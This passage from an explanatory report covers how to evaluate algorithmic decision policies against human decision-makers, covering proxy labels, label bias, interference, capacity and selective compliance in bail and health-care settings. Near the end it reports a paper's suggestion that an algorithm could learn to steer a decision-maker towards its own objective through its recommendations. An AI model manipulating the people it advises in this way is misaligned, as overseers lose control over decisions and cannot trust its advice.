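For such aims, Kleinberg and colleagues had only indirect evidence, from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave bail guidelines based on predicted risk to eight of 16 judges, chosen at random. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weak, because judges might also follow official guidelines to avoid blame.

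### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

A log can also mismeasure an outcome that everyone wants. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that matters to the human, Y*, from the proxy that a model learns to predict, Y. A policy's gain on Y equals its gain on Y* plus the change in the average error, Y − Y*. This error cancels if its average is the same under both policies, but not if it depends on who gets which action.

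Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 defendants each, and 30 in each would commit a crime if released. Police catch 20% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 40% in the other. A judge who jails half the defendants from each neighbourhood leaves 30 crimes and 9 arrests. A learner that minimises arrests jails everybody from the heavily policed neighbourhood, which cuts arrests by a third, to 6, but still leaves 30 crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes such errors to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

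The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It predicts medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the score at which patients were automatically selected, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care.

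The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
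| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An analyst with only cost data would pick the first model, which is the worst of the three at finding sick patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) warn in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

### More inputs can make a biased label worse

Extra information usually improves predictions, but it can make them worse when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this with a simple model in which arrests depend on both a person's behaviour and how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood. The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from the paper's settings if the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Every variable has a variance of 1.

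| Inputs | Error for future arrests | Error for future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average for everybody) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of criminal behaviour worse than using no model. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of crimes. The model still gives that person the higher risk score.

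Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for when to leave out an input. An input does harm if its relationships with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike on the other inputs (assuming that predictions change linearly with the input). The log records only the proxy, so the sign of the input's relationship with the true outcome has to come from knowledge of the subject.

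Another test of the idea used a synthetic version of the health care data. One cost model used 128 facts about current health, and another used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic facts. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme.

The damage isn't always large. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) predicted diabetes from survey data in which the label was a past diagnosis. Adding insurance status left accuracy at 85.8% but made the model underestimate uninsured people's risk even more.

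One way to correct for missed diagnoses is to model how the diagnosis label arises. According to earlier research, 16% of insured diabetics and 29% of uninsured ones have no diagnosis. If 10% of each group had a diagnosis, the true rates of diabetes would be about 10/0.84 = 11.9% for the insured and 10/0.71 = 14.1% for the uninsured. A model with this kind of correction reached 86.2% accuracy, about the same as a model trained on people's true disease status.

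The correction needs an outside estimate of how many cases the label misses. Blood tests can provide one for diabetes, but nothing can reliably provide one for crime. If the correction uses race, it may also violate the American legal doctrine of "no disparate treatment", as Mikhaeil and colleagues point out. The same objection applies to ranking each racial group separately in bail decisions.

### What adoption itself changes

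Even if an estimate was correct for the log, putting the new policy into use can make it wrong in several ways.

| Change | Assumption that fails | Sign in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's treatment affects another's outcome | Consistency | Untreated people fare differently where more of their contacts get treatment | Randomise the share treated across whole towns or clinics |
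| Capacity runs out | The policy's action is always available | Choices change when beds or cells fill up | Apply the real limit in each period |
| People adapt to the rule | A given record means what it meant before | Cases pile up just past the cut-off | Use facts that are hard to alter, and keep collecting outcomes |
| The population shifts | The mix of cases and their responses stay the same | New records look different, or predictions become less accurate | Reweight the cases, or collect new outcomes |
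| Staff follow advice selectively | The policy makes every decision | Staff accept advice more often for some groups | Randomise who sees the advice, and evaluate the final decisions |

A decision's effects on other people can distort an estimate. Suppose 90% of vaccinated people stay healthy. Among the unvaccinated, the share rises steadily from 60% if nobody else has the vaccine to 90% if everybody else does. In a log where half the population got the vaccine, 75% of the unvaccinated stayed healthy. Comparing the two groups in this log gives an estimated gain of 15 percentage points from vaccinating everybody instead of nobody, but the real gain is 30.

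A simulation can also overstate the gain. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if the police jail one drug dealer, another may take that dealer's place, so their simulated reductions in other crimes may be too large. This problem doesn't affect their estimates for missed court dates.

Researchers can model how each person's outcome depends on the treatment of their contacts. *Off-policy causal estimation in networks* (2026) shows that if such a model omits some of these effects, the bias depends on the size of the omitted effects and on how far the new policy departs from the old one. *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* (2026) describes a method that learns who affects whom while it assigns treatments, so it can't be used with only a log.

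Limited capacity can make a human look careless. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a judge wants to release half of all defendants, but the jail is full on the first day. The judge releases everybody that day and half the next day, or 75% overall. An algorithm that releases the safest 75% each day seems to do better, but on the first day the jail has no room for the other 25%. When the researchers held the algorithm to the city's actual release rate in each three-month period, its gains barely changed. Because this check uses three-month periods, though, it could miss shortages that last a few days.

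People adapt most easily when the rule depends on something they report themselves. Suppose the clinic treats anyone who reports pain of at least 7 out of 10, because treatment raised recovery by 0.30 among such patients in the log. Some patients with milder illness, for whom treatment lowers recovery by 0.10, learn to report 7. If one of them is treated for every two genuine cases, the average gain among treated patients falls to 0.17. A criminal record is harder to alter than a pain score, so bail rules are less vulnerable to this problem.

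A change in the mix of cases is easier to correct if each kind of patient still responds to treatment in the same way. If 60% of the clinic's patients were severe instead of 40%, the value of treating only severe patients would fall from 0.72 to 0.68. The doctors' value would fall further, from 0.648 to 0.582, so the gain from switching would rise.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested for changes over time by training on cases from 2008 to 2012 and evaluating on early 2013, and found gains at least as large. However, laws can change more abruptly than defendants do. *Deterrence Effects* explains that New York's 2020 bail reform made most defendants ineligible for cash bail or detention before trial. For those defendants, judges now have only one of the two options recorded in the older log.

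When staff can ignore the policy, the gain depends on which advice they follow. If the clinic's doctors start treating all severe patients but don't change how they treat mild ones, the gain is 0.060 out of a possible 0.072. If they follow only the advice about mild patients, it is 0.012.

Staff may also respond differently to the same information about different people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk assessment lowered the chance of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have barely changed, so an analyst who looked only at that rate would have missed both effects.

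*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) suggests that an algorithm could learn how a decision-maker responds to its recommendations and choose them to steer that person towards its own objective. This could help if a loan manager is prejudiced, but it would do harm in the clinic, where the doctors resist the recommendations because they know about the kidney damage.

### Holding the human to the same standard

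Defenders of algorithms can reply that humans have these problems too. Judges learn about crime largely from arrests, doctors' habits become outdated, and a human can fill a jail as easily as an algorithm can. Obermeyer and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison of humans and algorithms, because doctors helped decide which patients entered the extra-care programme. The table compares the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the total, with groups of the same size chosen by the researchers' models.

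| How patients were chosen | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Even the model with the biased label found more illness than the existing process did, although it chose slightly fewer Black patients. This doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly, because eligibility rules also affected enrolment and the doctors may have preferred patients likely to benefit over the most ill. The right response to the flawed proxy was a better label, which led the model to find more illness and choose more Black patients than the existing process did.

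A fair comparison must therefore judge the human and the algorithm on the same outcomes, with the same cases and the same capacity. It should count the decisions staff make after seeing the advice. The people responsible should also say what else they value, and how much, before they see the results. Otherwise, they can explain away a poor result by pointing to an unrecorded aim, because some set of preferences can justify almost any pattern of decisions, as Rambachan shows.

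Outcomes alone may still not show who knows more. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies whether a test can identify the better informed of two decision-makers when nobody observes what the other action would have achieved or knows what information each of them has. If they decide one after the other, no test can. If they decide simultaneously, a test exists, but it gives the person in charge a reason to make worse decisions. The results are more positive when decision-makers have to forecast the consequences of the actions taken. A clinic could have its doctors and its algorithm forecast each patient's chance of recovery under the chosen treatment, then check both sets of forecasts against what happened.
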